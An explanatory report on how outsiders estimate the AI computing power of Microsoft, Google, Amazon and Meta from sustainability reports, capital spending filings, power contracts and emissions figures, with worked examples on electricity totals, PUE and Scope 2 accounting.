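# What hyperscalers' sustainability reports, capital spending filings and power contracts reveal about AI computing power

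## What outsiders are trying to count, and from which documents

Hyperscalers are the companies that run data centers at the largest scale. Four American ones, Microsoft, Google (with its parent company Alphabet), Amazon and Meta, own or rent much of the world's AI compute, meaning the chips that can train or run AI models. These chips are called accelerators, and the main kinds are Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. None of the four companies publishes how many accelerators it has or how it divides them between training and inference, which is running a trained model to produce output. Outsiders have to estimate both from documents the companies produce for other reasons: yearly sustainability reports, investor filings and long-term electricity contracts.

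The research group Epoch AI keeps a public tally of who owns the world's AI compute. Its *Hyperscalers control most compute* puts the combined share of the four companies and Oracle at 71% at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google alone at about a quarter of the total, equivalent to around 5 million Nvidia H100s. The H100 serves as a common unit because chips differ too much for a bare count to be meaningful. The group's *AI Chip Owners* converts other chips to H100-equivalents by dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's, then multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the H100's peak rate, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. These figures measure theoretical capacity, and actual performance varies with the workload.

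Estimates of Google's compute differ by about a factor of three depending on whether they count everything the company owns, only what is running, or only what its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, uses. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, of which about 3.4 million were running, since months can pass between a chip's sale and its being switched on. Of those running, about 1.6 million served DeepMind, and the rest served cloud customers, advertising systems and other products.

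### Why anyone wants the total

AI models are software, so a company can run as many copies as its chips and electricity allow. Almost any forecast of AI's effect on the economy therefore depends on the chip count. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* made one such calculation in late 2025, starting from the roughly 480,000 H100-equivalents that OpenAI seemed to have for inference, enough for about 10²⁵ operations a day. The company's GPT-5 model probably needed 100 to 600 billion operations to produce one token, a fragment of text about the size of a short word. Using these figures and data on ChatGPT use, the paper estimated that OpenAI could produce about 19 trillion tokens a day.

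The next step was to convert tokens into an equivalent number of workers. A person who thinks at 380 words a minute for eight hours gets through about 240,000 tokens, so OpenAI's output would match that of 80 million people. But GPT-5 needed far more tokens than that to finish software tasks that take a person a day, and on that basis the answer fell to between 2.4 and 24 million. The combined estimate was 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million, and it covered only tasks the model could already do. Very little of that range comes from uncertainty about chips. Epoch AI's interval for OpenAI's whole stock ran from 0.8 to 1.4 million H100-equivalents, a factor of less than two. An exact chip count would fix one term in the calculation but leave the estimate highly uncertain.

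The same chips can run many slow copies of an AI or fewer fast ones, so speed matters as well as number. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, projected that by the end of 2027 a leading company could run about a million copies of a superhuman AI at 50 times human thinking speed, using 6% of its compute. Dean derived this from estimates of world chip production and each company's share, and described the public information behind them as "scarce and uncertain".

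Government regulators whose rules apply only above some level of computing power need the count to know who exceeds it. Designers of international AI agreements face the same problem with higher stakes, because many of their proposals rely on a compute threshold, an amount of computing power above which a party could break the agreement. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and explains that most existing chips would come under control through declarations that parties make when they join. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes inspectors who would visit data centers, count the chips and install cameras. Someone then has to judge whether the declarations are accurate. Five of the eight proposals include monitoring power consumption, five include reporting compute use, and two include financial intelligence,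 so the evidence they call for overlaps a good deal with what hyperscalers already publish.

According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), the practicality of a threshold depends partly on its size relative to all AI compute, because a small fraction of the total could fall within the margin of error. Public estimates have wide margins of error. Using Epoch AI's data, Koopmanschap and Barten found that outsiders could trace about 78% of the world's AI chips to an owner but could locate the buildings for only 15%. For Google's TPUs alone, Epoch AI's estimate ranges from 3.1 to 4.5 million H100-equivalents. The difference would fill about 140 data centers of 10 MW each, roughly the smallest size that satellites reliably detect.

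### What the companies let slip

The companies do release some figures. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors in October 2026 that its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), installs an AI accelerator about every 14 seconds (Millward, 2026, *Amazon Q3 Earnings*). At that pace, AWS would install about 2.25 million chips in a year. Jassy did not say which chips these are. They would equal about 1.5 million H100s in computing power if all were Trainium2, an older Amazon design, and about 5.7 million if all were Nvidia GB200s. Jassy also said that inference brings in "well over" half of the division's AI revenue, but its share of the chips may be different.

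Other company disclosures are also incomplete. Alphabet's finance chief has said that around half of the company's machine-learning compute served its cloud business in 2025, without giving the total. Amazon disclosed that it had deployed 1.4 million Trainium2 chips by early 2026, but this figure covers only one model of chip. Meta announced in January 2024 that it aimed to finish the year with the equivalent of 600,000 H100s, and Epoch AI notes that Meta never confirmed whether it met that target.

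OpenAI, which rents nearly all its compute, has disclosed the clearest year-by-year figures for its capacity: 0.2 gigawatts (GW, or thousands of megawatts) at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), it is the only leading AI developer to have published such a series. In 2025 OpenAI used about half its compute for inference and half for research and training. No hyperscaler has published comparable figures, so researchers who need to estimate each company's capacity use proxies. The supplement to *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (2026), for example, uses shares of the cloud market.

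### Three kinds of document

A **sustainability report** is a mostly voluntary annual document that a company's environmental staff write for customers, employees, campaigners, people who live near the data centers, and climate-minded investors. It covers the whole business. Amazon's summary of its 2025 edition, for example, discusses packaging and electric delivery vans before data centers. The electricity total is the useful figure for counting chips, but it also includes offices, warehouses and much computing unrelated to AI.

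Companies with shares on an American exchange must make **securities filings**, which report their finances to the Securities and Exchange Commission every quarter and every year so that investors can judge what the shares are worth. These filings include capital expenditure, or capex, which is spending on long-lived assets such as buildings, servers and chips. The figure is large and hard to interpret. In its third-quarter results, Amazon (2026) reported that net purchases of property and equipment over the past twelve months had risen by $94.8 billion, primarily because of AI, but it did not say how many chips it had bought. *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) notes that the $220 billion Amazon plans to spend in 2026 also pays for robots and satellites. Executives often add detail when they discuss results with analysts, and Jassy's 14 seconds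 came from such a call.

A **power contract** is a private agreement in which a hyperscaler secures electricity, or the right to claim clean electricity, from a utility or power plant owner, often for decades. Outsiders seldom see the text. They learn of a contract when the company announces it or a regulator has to approve it, and the details made public are usually its size in megawatts, its location and a start date some years off. Brandt (2026), in *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report*, counts more than 240 Google agreements since 2010, for nearly 35 GW. Contracts cover plans further into the future than the other documents do, but the plants involved may open late or never.

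### Megawatts and megawatt-hours

A megawatt (MW) measures the rate at which a site draws electricity at a given moment. A megawatt-hour (MWh) is the amount of electricity a site uses if it draws one megawatt for an hour. Sustainability reports give the amount used in a year, while announcements about data centers and power plants nearly always give rates. Dividing a year's megawatt-hours by the 8,760 hours in a year gives the average load in megawatts, so a site that uses 876,000 MWh a year has an average load of 100 MW.

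Not all of that reaches the computers, because cooling and power distribution use some of it. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the site's total electricity divided by the electricity that reaches the computing equipment. At a PUE of 1.15, the 100 MW site delivers about 87 MW to its computers. Google reports an average PUE of 1.09 and Amazon 1.14. The average in an industry survey that Brandt cites was 1.54, at which the same site would deliver only 65 MW. The computing equipment includes storage and ordinary servers as well as accelerators, so at most 87 MW goes to AI.

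It is often unclear whether a published power figure covers only the computing equipment or the whole site, which draws more power by a factor called the PUE. Epoch AI thinks it 90% likely that OpenAI's 1.9 GW covers computing equipment alone. If it covers whole sites, the equipment gets between 1.1 and 1.7 GW, depending on the buildings.

Press reports add to the confusion by mixing up energy used, capacity installed and capacity contracted. The 100 MW site can illustrate this too, with some invented but ordinary numbers. Its installed capacity, the power its equipment could draw with every machine busy, might be 130 MW. To match its yearly consumption with solar power, the operator might contract for 400 MW of panels, because a solar farm that produces a quarter of its maximum over the year averages 100 MW. A newspaper could truthfully report 100, 130 or 400 MW for this site, but only the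 first two figures are of much use for estimating how many computers are in it.

The number of homes a company says its power contracts could supply depends heavily on the output it assumes. Amazon describes its 42 GW of carbon-free capacity as enough for 13 million American homes, while Google describes its smaller 35 GW portfolio as enough for over 28 million. According to a footnote on Google's page, its calculation assumes that every plant runs at full output for all 8,760 hours of the year, which wind and solar farms cannot do. Using Google's figure for household use, Amazon's 13 million homes would need an average of about 16 GW, or 38% of its quoted capacity. At the same percentage, Google's portfolio would supply about 11 million homes. Google did allow for the plants' expected output elsewhere on the page, when it compared the 12 GW it contracted in 2025 with the electricity use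 of Greece.

### Three tests for a figure

Counting AI compute would ideally rely on figures for each site and month that separate AI from other computing and training from inference. Published figures are much coarser. Microsoft did not report quarterly revenue for Azure, its cloud business, until October 2026 (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B*). *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) finds no formal split between AI and conventional cloud services in the hyperscalers' revenue, and the capex figures have no such split either.

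Timeliness is how soon a figure is published after the period it covers. Amazon published its results for the quarter that ended on 30 September 2026 on 29 October. Google's environmental report for 2025 came out on 30 June 2026. Microsoft's report took longer. *Responsibly building the AI future* (Smith and Nakagawa, 2026) introduced it on 9 July 2026, but it covers the fiscal year that ended in June 2025, so some of the electricity it counts was used two years earlier. Delay matters more when demand is growing fast, and Google's electricity demand rose 37% in 2025. The average for that year roughly describes demand in the middle of it, a year before the report came out. If demand kept rising at the same rate, it was already more than a third above that average by then.

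How well a figure can be verified depends on who can check it and what they have access to. Auditors examine the accounts in an annual securities filing, but there may be nobody outside the company who can check a remark on an earnings call, and only the parties to a confidential power contract, and perhaps a regulator, can see it. Outsiders can estimate the same quantity in two ways and compare the results. Epoch AI did this for OpenAI's compute. For the end of 2025, OpenAI's disclosed power implied 1.74 million H100-equivalents, and its reported spending on cloud services implied 1.64 million. For the end of 2024, the two estimates were 384,000 and 506,000, a gap of about a third, though their error ranges overlapped.

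## How much electricity each company reports

Microsoft, Google and Meta each publish an annual electricity total. Microsoft used 37.0 terawatt-hours (TWh, or millions of megawatt-hours) in the year to June 2025, and Google used about 43.6 TWh in calendar 2025. Adding the growth Meta reported for 2025 to its 2024 total gives about 24.9 TWh. One TWh a year is an average load of 114 MW, so the three companies together averaged about 12 GW. Amazon publishes emissions, water and efficiency figures, but the data table in its main report has no electricity total.

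The three totals are not quite comparable. The reporting years differ, and so does the treatment of rented buildings.

### Operational control and colocation

All four companies decide what to include using operational control, a rule from the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, the usual standard for corporate emissions accounts. Under this rule, a company reports the facilities it runs, whether or not it owns them. Amazon defines operational control as the authority to set a site's operating policies, according to Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants' Review Report* of May 2026 on the company's renewable electricity. The rule applies regardless of whose work the machines do, so if an AI developer rents servers in one of Microsoft's data centers, the electricity appears in Microsoft's total.

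The rule is harder to apply to colocation, where a company rents space and power for its own servers in someone else's data center. The tenant controls the servers, while the landlord usually controls the cooling and the power supply. The Protocol classes emissions from the energy a company buys as Scope 2 and emissions from its suppliers and customers as Scope 3. Electricity for the servers belongs in the tenant's Scope 2. The landlord's overhead, the electricity that never reaches a server, could go in the tenant's Scope 2 or Scope 3. Companies calculate Scope 2 from their electricity records, so this choice can also change the electricity total they report.

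Suppose a tenant's servers draw 10 MW in a building with a PUE of 1.4, so cooling and power distribution take another 4 MW. For the same computing, the tenant would report 87,600 MWh a year if it counted only its servers and 122,640 MWh, or 40% more, if it included the overhead.

For leased data centers, Google's electricity total includes the power its own equipment uses but not the overhead. According to Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants' Review Report* of June 2026 on Alphabet, the equipment's electricity goes into Scope 2 and the overhead goes into a Scope 3 category for leased assets. Google reports 555,000 tonnes of emissions in that category, which corresponds to about 1.6 TWh of overhead at the average emissions per megawatt-hour of the grids it uses. That is less than 4% of the company's electricity. If the landlords' buildings have PUEs between 1.25 and 1.5, Google's servers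 in them would use between 3 and 6 TWh. This estimate is very rough, and it is too low if Google subtracted any clean-power purchases from those emissions.

According to a footnote in Meta's *2025 Environmental Data Index* (2025), the company moved overhead at its leased data centers from Scope 3 to Scope 2 in 2023 to follow the operational control rule more closely, although the document's methodology pages still list this overhead under Scope 3. Google and Meta therefore apply the same rule to the same kind of building but classify the overhead differently.

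Microsoft and Amazon are less explicit about overhead. The boundary statement in Microsoft's *Environmental Data Fact Sheet 2026* (2026) includes leased data centers but doesn't mention overhead. Microsoft doesn't list the Scope 3 category for leased assets that Google uses, so the overhead may be in its electricity total, though it could also be in another Scope 3 category. Amazon's definition covers "owned, leased, and co-located" data center infrastructure and doesn't mention overhead either.

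### Microsoft

Microsoft reports using 10.8 TWh of electricity in the year to June 2020, then 13.6, 18.2, 23.6, 29.8 and 37.0 TWh in the following five years. The latest increase, 7.2 TWh, was the largest of the five, although the growth rate, 24%, was the lowest. Growth was fastest, at 33%, in the year to June 2022, which ended before ChatGPT came out. Ordinary cloud computing could evidently raise the total quickly by itself, so an outsider can't assume that all the growth since then comes from AI.

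Microsoft's electricity use has also grown faster than its revenue. It used 75 MWh per million dollars of revenue in the year to June 2020 and 131 MWh five years later. That is consistent with Microsoft earning a larger share of its revenue from data centers and a smaller share from software that runs on customers' own machines, but the figures don't separate AI from the rest of the cloud business.

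Microsoft's 37.0 TWh covers a reporting year that ended six months before Google's, though S&P Global (2026) gives it as Microsoft's use in 2025. If Microsoft's electricity use kept growing at 24% a year, the company used about 41 TWh in calendar 2025. That would reduce the gap between it and Google in 2025 from 6.6 TWh to less than 3 TWh.

The 2026 fact sheet also contains Microsoft's first table of electricity use by location. It lists 29 places, each a metropolitan area or regional cluster that may contain several data centers. Boydton, Virginia, used the most electricity, at 3.1 TWh, an average load of about 355 MW. Des Moines was next (246 MW), followed by San Antonio (164 MW), Quincy in Washington State (158 MW), Dublin (149 MW) and Hollands Kroon in the Netherlands (147 MW). These six places used two-thirds of the electricity in the table. Sydney, near the bottom, averaged less than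 1 MW.

The table covers only data centers that Microsoft owns, so the company may have substantial computing in Sydney despite the low figure there. The 29 places add up to 15.9 TWh, or 43% of the company's total, and S&P Global calculates the same share. Microsoft leaves out electricity used to test new buildings before they enter service, and a few small locations that together make up less than 1% of what its owned data centers use.

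The other 21.1 TWh went mostly to leased data centers, although Microsoft doesn't publish the split. That figure also includes offices and laboratories, but they can't account for much of it. Meta's offices used 0.36 TWh in 2024, and everything Google runs outside its data centers used at most 1.6 TWh in 2025. Even if Microsoft's offices and laboratories used twice Google's maximum, its leased data centers would have used about 18 TWh, more than the ones it owns. That is an average load of about 2 GW, and the table doesn't show where those leased data centers are.

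Uncertainty about overhead matters more for Microsoft than for Google because Microsoft leases so much data center space. Amazon cites an average PUE of 1.25 for public cloud data centers. At that PUE, the servers would get 14.4 of 18 TWh if Microsoft's figure includes the landlords' overhead, and all 18 TWh if it doesn't. The difference is an average load of about 410 MW, which is more than Boydton uses.

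Microsoft also publishes totals for four world regions, and comparing them with the list of places gives an idea of where the leased sites are. The comparison below counts Australia and New Zealand as part of Asia, and Mexico as part of Latin America.

| Region | All electricity, year to June 2025 | Owned data centers in the list | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 20.9 TWh | 11.7 TWh | 56% |
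| Europe, Middle East and Africa | 10.0 TWh | 3.5 TWh | 36% |
| Asia | 5.5 TWh | 0.7 TWh | 13% |
| Latin America | 0.7 TWh | 0.006 TWh | 1% |
| World | 37.0 TWh | 15.9 TWh | 43% |

The list is a reasonable guide to the United States and a few European countries, especially Ireland, the Netherlands and Sweden. It gives no location for 4.8 TWh of electricity used in Asia, equivalent to an average load of nearly 550 MW. Some figures are estimates. Where Microsoft has no direct data for a data center, it multiplies the site's capacity in megawatts by a standard coefficient, so the estimate doesn't reflect whether the site is unusually busy or idle.

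### Google

Google used 43.6 TWh of electricity in 2025, according to New Project Media's *Google's global electricity consumption grew to 43.6 TWh last year*. That is an average load of about 5 GW. Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026) reports that demand rose 27% in 2024 and 37% in 2025, reaching about 3.5 times its 2019 level. Together, these figures imply that Google used roughly 31.8 TWh in 2024, 25 TWh in 2023 and 12.5 TWh in 2019. Growth averaged 23% a year from 2019 to 2025, so the 2025 increase was well above the company's usual pace.

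Ernst & Young lists a slightly higher figure for 2025, 44.05 TWh. This is Google's total energy consumption, which also includes natural gas, other fuels, and purchased heating and cooling. Mistaking it for electricity would overstate the average load by about 50 MW, which is small for a company of Google's size but as much as a large data center draws.

Published growth rates for 2025 are 37%, 38% and 39%. The 37% in Axios is the growth in the whole company's electricity demand. The other two are for the data centers alone, which used a little over 42 TWh, 11.8 TWh more than in 2024. New Project Media describes this increase as almost 39%. The exact percentage depends on the unrounded total. Growth was 38.9% if the data centers used 42.1 TWh, and 38.4% if they used 42.5 TWh.

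Google's total electricity use grew 37% to 43.6 TWh, which is also an increase of 11.8 TWh. Nearly all of the additional electricity therefore went to data centers, while use in offices and elsewhere stayed at a little over 1 TWh. The company's growth rate is lower than the 39% for data centers only because its starting figure includes that other use. New Project Media's headline applies the 39% to the company total, which would require an increase of 12.2 TWh. The difference has little effect on an estimate of Google's computing, since one percentage point of growth equals about 36 MW of average load.

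The lack of energy figures by location is a bigger gap. The schedule that Ernst & Young reviewed divides emissions among four regions but gives only a worldwide figure for energy, so an outsider can't tell from it whether the additional 11.8 TWh went to new sites or to older ones where Google added equipment. Where the company has no bills or meter readings, it estimates electricity use from floor area. That is a poor guide in a data center, because a room full of accelerators can draw many times as much power as a room of the same size full of storage.

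### Meta

Meta used 7.2 TWh of electricity in 2020, 9.4 in 2021, 11.5 in 2022, 15.3 in 2023 and 18.4 in 2024. Annual growth ranged from 20% to 33%, with no clear trend. In 2024, data centers used 98% of the electricity and offices used 2%.

Meta published its report on 2025 on 19 November 2026, nearly eleven months after the year ended. *Meta rethinks climate goal as AI emissions soar 45%* (Harder, 2026) reports that electricity use rose 35%, and *Meta contemplates net-zero timeline reset* (Clancy, 2026) attributes the rise to new data centers. Adding 35% to the 2024 total gives about 24.9 TWh, an average load of 2.8 GW. Rounding in the percentage changes this by only 0.1 TWh either way, but the result would also change if Meta has revised its 2024 figure.

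Meta's index for 2024 is the most useful of the four companies' documents for tracing electricity to particular places. It names 18 data centers, which together used 14.9 TWh, or 81% of the company's total. The largest by average load were Prineville, Oregon (197 MW), Altoona, Iowa (181 MW), and Sarpy, Nebraska (144 MW).

The index gives figures for each site over several years, so it also shows how long a new data center takes to fill up. Eagle Mountain in Utah had an average load of 26 MW in 2021, 58 MW in 2022, 90 MW in 2023 and 127 MW in 2024. DeKalb in Illinois went from half a megawatt to 43 MW over the same period. An analyst who assumed that either site drew its full power from the day it opened would have greatly overestimated its load for at least three years. Older sites changed much less. Fort Worth's average load, for example, rose from 107 MW in 2020 to 127 MW in 2024.

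One Meta site, in New Albany, Ohio, used 34% less electricity in 2024 than in 2023, and the index gives no reason. Meta may have retired old servers or emptied buildings to make room for new equipment. In either case, the drop would be a misleading sign of its plans for the site.

Meta reports its leased data centers as a single line with no locations. They used 0.8 TWh in 2020 and 3.1 TWh in 2024, when they made up 17% of Meta's total. The biggest percentage increase came in 2023, when the figure almost doubled from 1.1 to 2.2 TWh. Meta also moved the landlords' overhead into Scope 2 that year. If it started including the overhead in its electricity figures at the same time, part of the increase is an accounting change. In that case, the servers alone would have used about 1.75 TWh in 2023 at a PUE of 1.25, 58% more than the year before, or 1.46 TWh at a PUE of 1.5, 32% more. Meta's leased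 computing grew quickly on either assumption, but possibly at only a third of the rate that the published figures imply.

The accounting change would also affect Meta's total. At a PUE of 1.25, it would explain about four percentage points of the 33% growth the company reported for 2023.

Meta groups warehouses, network equipment and colocation facilities that use less than 100,000 MWh a year under "other data center-related facilities", which used 0.1 TWh in 2024. It separately lists every data center it owns and has switched on, however small. The total excludes electricity used to build new data centers, because Meta considers construction outside its operational control.

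### Amazon

Amazon reports that it matched 100% of its electricity use with renewable energy in 2025, so it must know how much electricity it uses. It calculates the percentage by adding the output of its renewable energy projects to the renewable share of the grid power it uses, then dividing by its total consumption. Ernst & Young's review of the result includes this formula but gives no megawatt-hour figure for any of the three quantities, and total consumption can't be worked out from the percentage alone. Such reviews can include a total, since Ernst & Young's review for Google gives that company's energy consumption to the nearest hundred megawatt-hours.

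Amazon's other documents don't state its total electricity use. The data table in its *2025 Sustainability Report* lists emissions for each year since 2019, and a separate Ernst & Young *Independent Accountants' Review Report* covers Amazon's own emissions and those from its purchased electricity, but neither gives megawatt-hours. Amazon's *Sustainability Report 2025 AWS Summary* lists the PUE and a water use of 0.12 liters per kilowatt-hour among the year's main figures. Both are ratios that involve electricity use, and the water figure offers a way to estimate the total. Amazon's *2025 sustainability reporting framework summary*, an index to items from the main reporting standards, refers readers to the main report for the company's approach to climate and energy.

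Another possible source is CDP, a nonprofit that sends companies detailed environmental questionnaires, including questions about energy use in megawatt-hours. Alphabet submits answers. Amazon uses CDP's platform to collect climate plans from its suppliers, but it is unclear whether Amazon publishes its own answers.

Neither Amazon's data table nor the two reviews support press reports that the company's electricity use rose 35% in 2025. The nearest figure in them is a 34% rise in emissions from purchased electricity, which Amazon attributes to its data centers and to electrifying its buildings and delivery vehicles. Those emissions are a poor substitute for electricity use because they also depend on how much clean power Amazon buys. They fell by half between 2019 and 2023, while the company was expanding. The 35% figure does match the growth in electricity use that Meta reported for 2025.

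The title of TechRadar's *Amazon reveals it used more energy than New Zealand in 2025* makes a claim about energy, but the article correctly describes the 34% increase as a rise in emissions. Amazon's data table has no energy total to check the comparison against.

New Energy World reports 131 TWh of carbon-free electricity production for Amazon. Over a year, that is an average of 15 GW, or 36% of the 42 GW of capacity in Amazon's clean-power projects. All the projects might generate roughly that much once they are complete, but some are still under development or construction, so the figure looks like an estimate of future output. It would be far too high as an estimate of the electricity Amazon's data centers used in 2025.

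Amazon says it added more data center capacity in 2025 than any other company, including more than 1.2 GW in the last quarter. Running at full power for a year, 1.2 GW of capacity would use 10.5 TWh, almost as much as Google's whole increase. But if the new buildings fill as slowly as Meta's did, they will use much less than that for several years.

Even if Amazon published its total electricity use, estimating the data centers' share would take more work than at the other three companies. Data centers use nearly all the electricity at Google and Meta, so treating the company total as the data center total is off by only 2 or 3%. The error would be larger at Amazon, which also counts warehouses, electric vehicle charging, offices and physical stores, including Whole Foods supermarkets, in its own consumption.

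### The four companies compared

Google's electricity use grew the most in its latest reporting year, by 11.8 TWh, compared with 7.2 TWh at Microsoft and about 6.4 TWh at Meta. These increases are equivalent to average loads of about 1.3 GW, 0.8 GW and 0.7 GW.

| Company | Latest total | Data center share | Detail by site | Leased sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 37.0 TWh (year to June 2025) | Not given; owned data centers alone are 43% | 29 places, owned data centers only | In the total, with no separate figure; probably about half of it |
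| Google | About 43.6 TWh (2025) | About 97% | None in the reviewed schedule | Own equipment in Scope 2, landlords' overhead in Scope 3 |
| Meta | 18.4 TWh (2024); about 24.9 TWh (2025) | 98% (2024) | 18 named data centers (2024) | One line for all of them, 3.1 TWh (2024) |
| Amazon | None in the data table or the two reviews | Not given | None in the same documents | Within the reporting boundary, with no figure |

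## Why emissions figures mislead as a measure of computing

All four companies publish their emissions, but these figures are a poor substitute for a missing electricity total, such as Amazon's. Reported emissions depend on how clean a company's electricity is and which contracts it holds, as well as on how much electricity its computers use. The contracts can make reported emissions fall even while the load grows by a third.

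### Two ways to count Scope 2

The Greenhouse Gas Protocol asks companies to count the emissions from their purchased electricity in two ways. The location-based method uses the average emissions of the grid that serves each site:

Location-based emissions = electricity used × average emissions per MWh on the local grid

The market-based method takes account of the company's contracts for clean power:

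Market-based emissions = (electricity used − clean electricity the company can claim) × emissions per MWh of the remaining supply

The company does the calculation for each grid it uses and adds up the results, in tonnes of carbon dioxide or the equivalent in other gases.

The claims take the form of energy attribute certificates. A wind or solar farm receives one certificate for each megawatt-hour it generates, and the company that uses up the certificate can count a megawatt-hour of its own electricity use as free of emissions. The farm can sell certificates together with its electricity, often in a long power purchase agreement, or separately, as "unbundled" certificates. A company that buys unbundled certificates still draws the same power from the same grid.

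For the remaining supply, companies should ideally use a "residual mix", the grid's average after subtracting the clean electricity that other buyers have claimed. Comprehensive residual mix figures exist only for Europe, so Google uses ordinary grid averages elsewhere. Alphabet acknowledges, in the schedules that Ernst & Young reviewed, that this may count the same clean electricity twice, once for the certificate holder and again in the average that everyone else uses.

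The 100 MW site in the earlier example uses 876,000 MWh a year. On a grid that emits 0.4 tonnes per MWh, its location-based emissions are 350,400 tonnes. If the operator buys 876,000 certificates, its market-based emissions are zero. If the operator then fills the site with accelerators, doubling the load to 200 MW, and buys twice as many certificates, location-based emissions double to 700,800 tonnes while market-based emissions stay at zero. If it instead adds no computers and lets its certificates lapse, market-based emissions rise from zero to 350,400 tonnes.

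Microsoft's North American operations come close to this example. Microsoft reports that they used 11.0 TWh of electricity in the year to June 2022 and 20.9 TWh three years later. Their market-based emissions rose from 30 tonnes to 1,232 tonnes between those two years, while their location-based emissions were 6.3 million tonnes in the later year.

### Microsoft's tenfold rise

Microsoft's worldwide market-based Scope 2 emissions rose from 259,090 tonnes in the year to June 2024 to 2,707,428 tonnes in the year to June 2025, more than tenfold. Its electricity use rose 24% and its location-based emissions 21%.

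Most of the jump comes from a change in what Microsoft counts. It had covered part of its consumption with "spot" certificates, which are unbundled certificates bought under agreements that deliver them all within two years. Microsoft stopped buying them in February 2025 and left them out of its accounts for the whole fiscal year. It now puts the money into long-term contracts, which it considers more effective.

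Microsoft doesn't publish how many spot certificates it used, but two of its percentages imply a minimum. In the year to June 2024, contracts and certificates of all kinds matched 100% of its electricity. Its "direct" renewable electricity, which excludes spot certificates but includes the renewable share of some local grids, came to 78%. Spot certificates must have covered at least the remaining 22%, or about 6.6 TWh. At the average emissions rate of the grids Microsoft uses, that electricity accounts for 2.2 million tonnes of emissions. If Microsoft had dropped the certificates a year earlier, the tenfold rise would probably have been about 10%, and possibly zero.

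The change affects Microsoft's total emissions. Trellis' *Microsoft adjusts climate agenda as emissions leap* reports that electricity went from 2% to 13% of the company's emissions, partly because of the dropped certificates. Under the Protocol's rules, Microsoft's total grew by 4.4 million tonnes, of which purchased electricity accounts for 2.4 million. Anyone who reads the total as a sign of how fast Microsoft is building data centers will misread more than half of the increase.

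### Google's fall

Google's market-based emissions have fallen while its electricity use has grown. According to ESG Dive, these emissions fell 3% in 2025, which Google credits to progress in sourcing clean energy in places such as the United States and Japan. The electricity its data centers used rose about 38%. The year before, Google reported a 12% fall in emissions from data center energy, while its electricity demand rose 27%. In Computer Weekly, Ressel of the Kairos Fellowship, a campaign group, objected that such figures use clean energy bought elsewhere to "obscure real emissions". Whether or not that criticism of Google's climate policy is fair, electricity use grew about 74% over two years in which reported emissions fell.

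Market-based figures are also a poor guide to where the computers are. The Asia-Pacific region produced two-thirds of Google's market-based emissions in 2025 but used a tenth of its electricity. Asia produced three-quarters of Microsoft's market-based emissions but used 15% of its electricity. Both companies hold fewer clean-power claims there, relative to their consumption, than in North America.

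### How well location-based figures track load

Google publishes its electricity use, so its figures can be used to test estimates made from emissions. The grids supplying Microsoft emitted an average of 0.325 tonnes per MWh in Microsoft's latest reporting year. Dividing Google's location-based emissions of 15.1 million tonnes by that average gives 46.6 TWh, 7% more than the 43.6 TWh Google used. Dividing its market-based emissions of 2.8 million tonnes by the same average gives 8.7 TWh, which is 80% too low.

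The emissions table in Amazon's main report has only one Scope 2 figure, 3.74 million tonnes, calculated by the market-based method. Dividing that figure by the same emissions rate would put Amazon's electricity use at 11.5 TWh, less than half of Meta's. That estimate isn't credible for a company expanding its data centers so quickly.

The 7% error for Google arises because it draws on dirtier grids, on average, than Microsoft does. Another schedule in Ernst & Young's review lists Google's electricity use by region: 32.2 TWh in North America, 6.3 TWh in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, 4.5 TWh in Asia-Pacific and 0.6 TWh in Latin America. In North America, emissions averaged 0.36 tonnes per MWh for Google's electricity and 0.30 for Microsoft's, so even within one region an analyst can't safely apply one company's average to another.

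Growth rates have a similar problem. The table below compares Microsoft's year to June 2025 with the year before.

| Region | Growth in electricity use | Growth in location-based emissions | Tonnes per MWh, latest year |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 26% | 22% | 0.30 |
| Europe, Middle East and Africa | 21% | 13% | 0.25 |
| Asia | 26% | 25% | 0.57 |
| Latin America | 12% | 34% | 0.12 |
| World | 24% | 21% | 0.32 |

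Microsoft's emissions growth was close to its growth in electricity use in Asia, lower in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, and nearly three times as high in Latin America. Some of these gaps reflect grids becoming cleaner or dirtier, and some reflect Microsoft expanding faster in some countries than in others. The errors also accumulate over time. Over five years, Microsoft's electricity use grew 3.4-fold, but its location-based emissions grew only 2.8-fold because its grids' average emissions per unit of electricity fell 19%. An estimate based on emissions alone would have missed about a quarter of the growth in electricity use.

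The grid averages are also old. For the year to June 2025, Microsoft used 2023 data for the United States and 2022 data for most other countries. A drop in its reported emissions per MWh may therefore reflect a power plant that closed two or three years earlier. The delay matters less if an analyst can divide emissions by the same published averages to recover electricity use, but that requires emissions for each grid, and the companies publish them only for large regions.

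On-site generation could become another source of error. When a company burns gas in its own turbines, the emissions count as Scope 1, so both Scope 2 figures leave out that part of the load. Microsoft has turned to new gas generators for several proposed projects, according to Trellis. The effect is tiny so far: in its latest reporting year, Microsoft used about 73,000 MWh of natural gas and 37 million MWh of electricity.

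### Capital goods

Scope 2 covers equipment that is already running. The closest figure for newly bought equipment is a Scope 3 category called capital goods, which covers the emissions from making servers, network equipment, buildings and other long-lived assets. Companies count all of these emissions in the year of purchase instead of spreading them over the asset's life, so a surge in construction should show up in this category quickly.

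Capital goods emissions did surge in the latest figures. Amazon's rose 43% in 2025, from 11.82 to 16.96 million tonnes, after growing 18% the year before. Microsoft's rose 44% in the year to June 2025, from 6.29 to 9.04 million tonnes, after growing 5% the year before. Capital goods accounted for 45% of the increase in Amazon's total footprint, which also includes its delivery vans.

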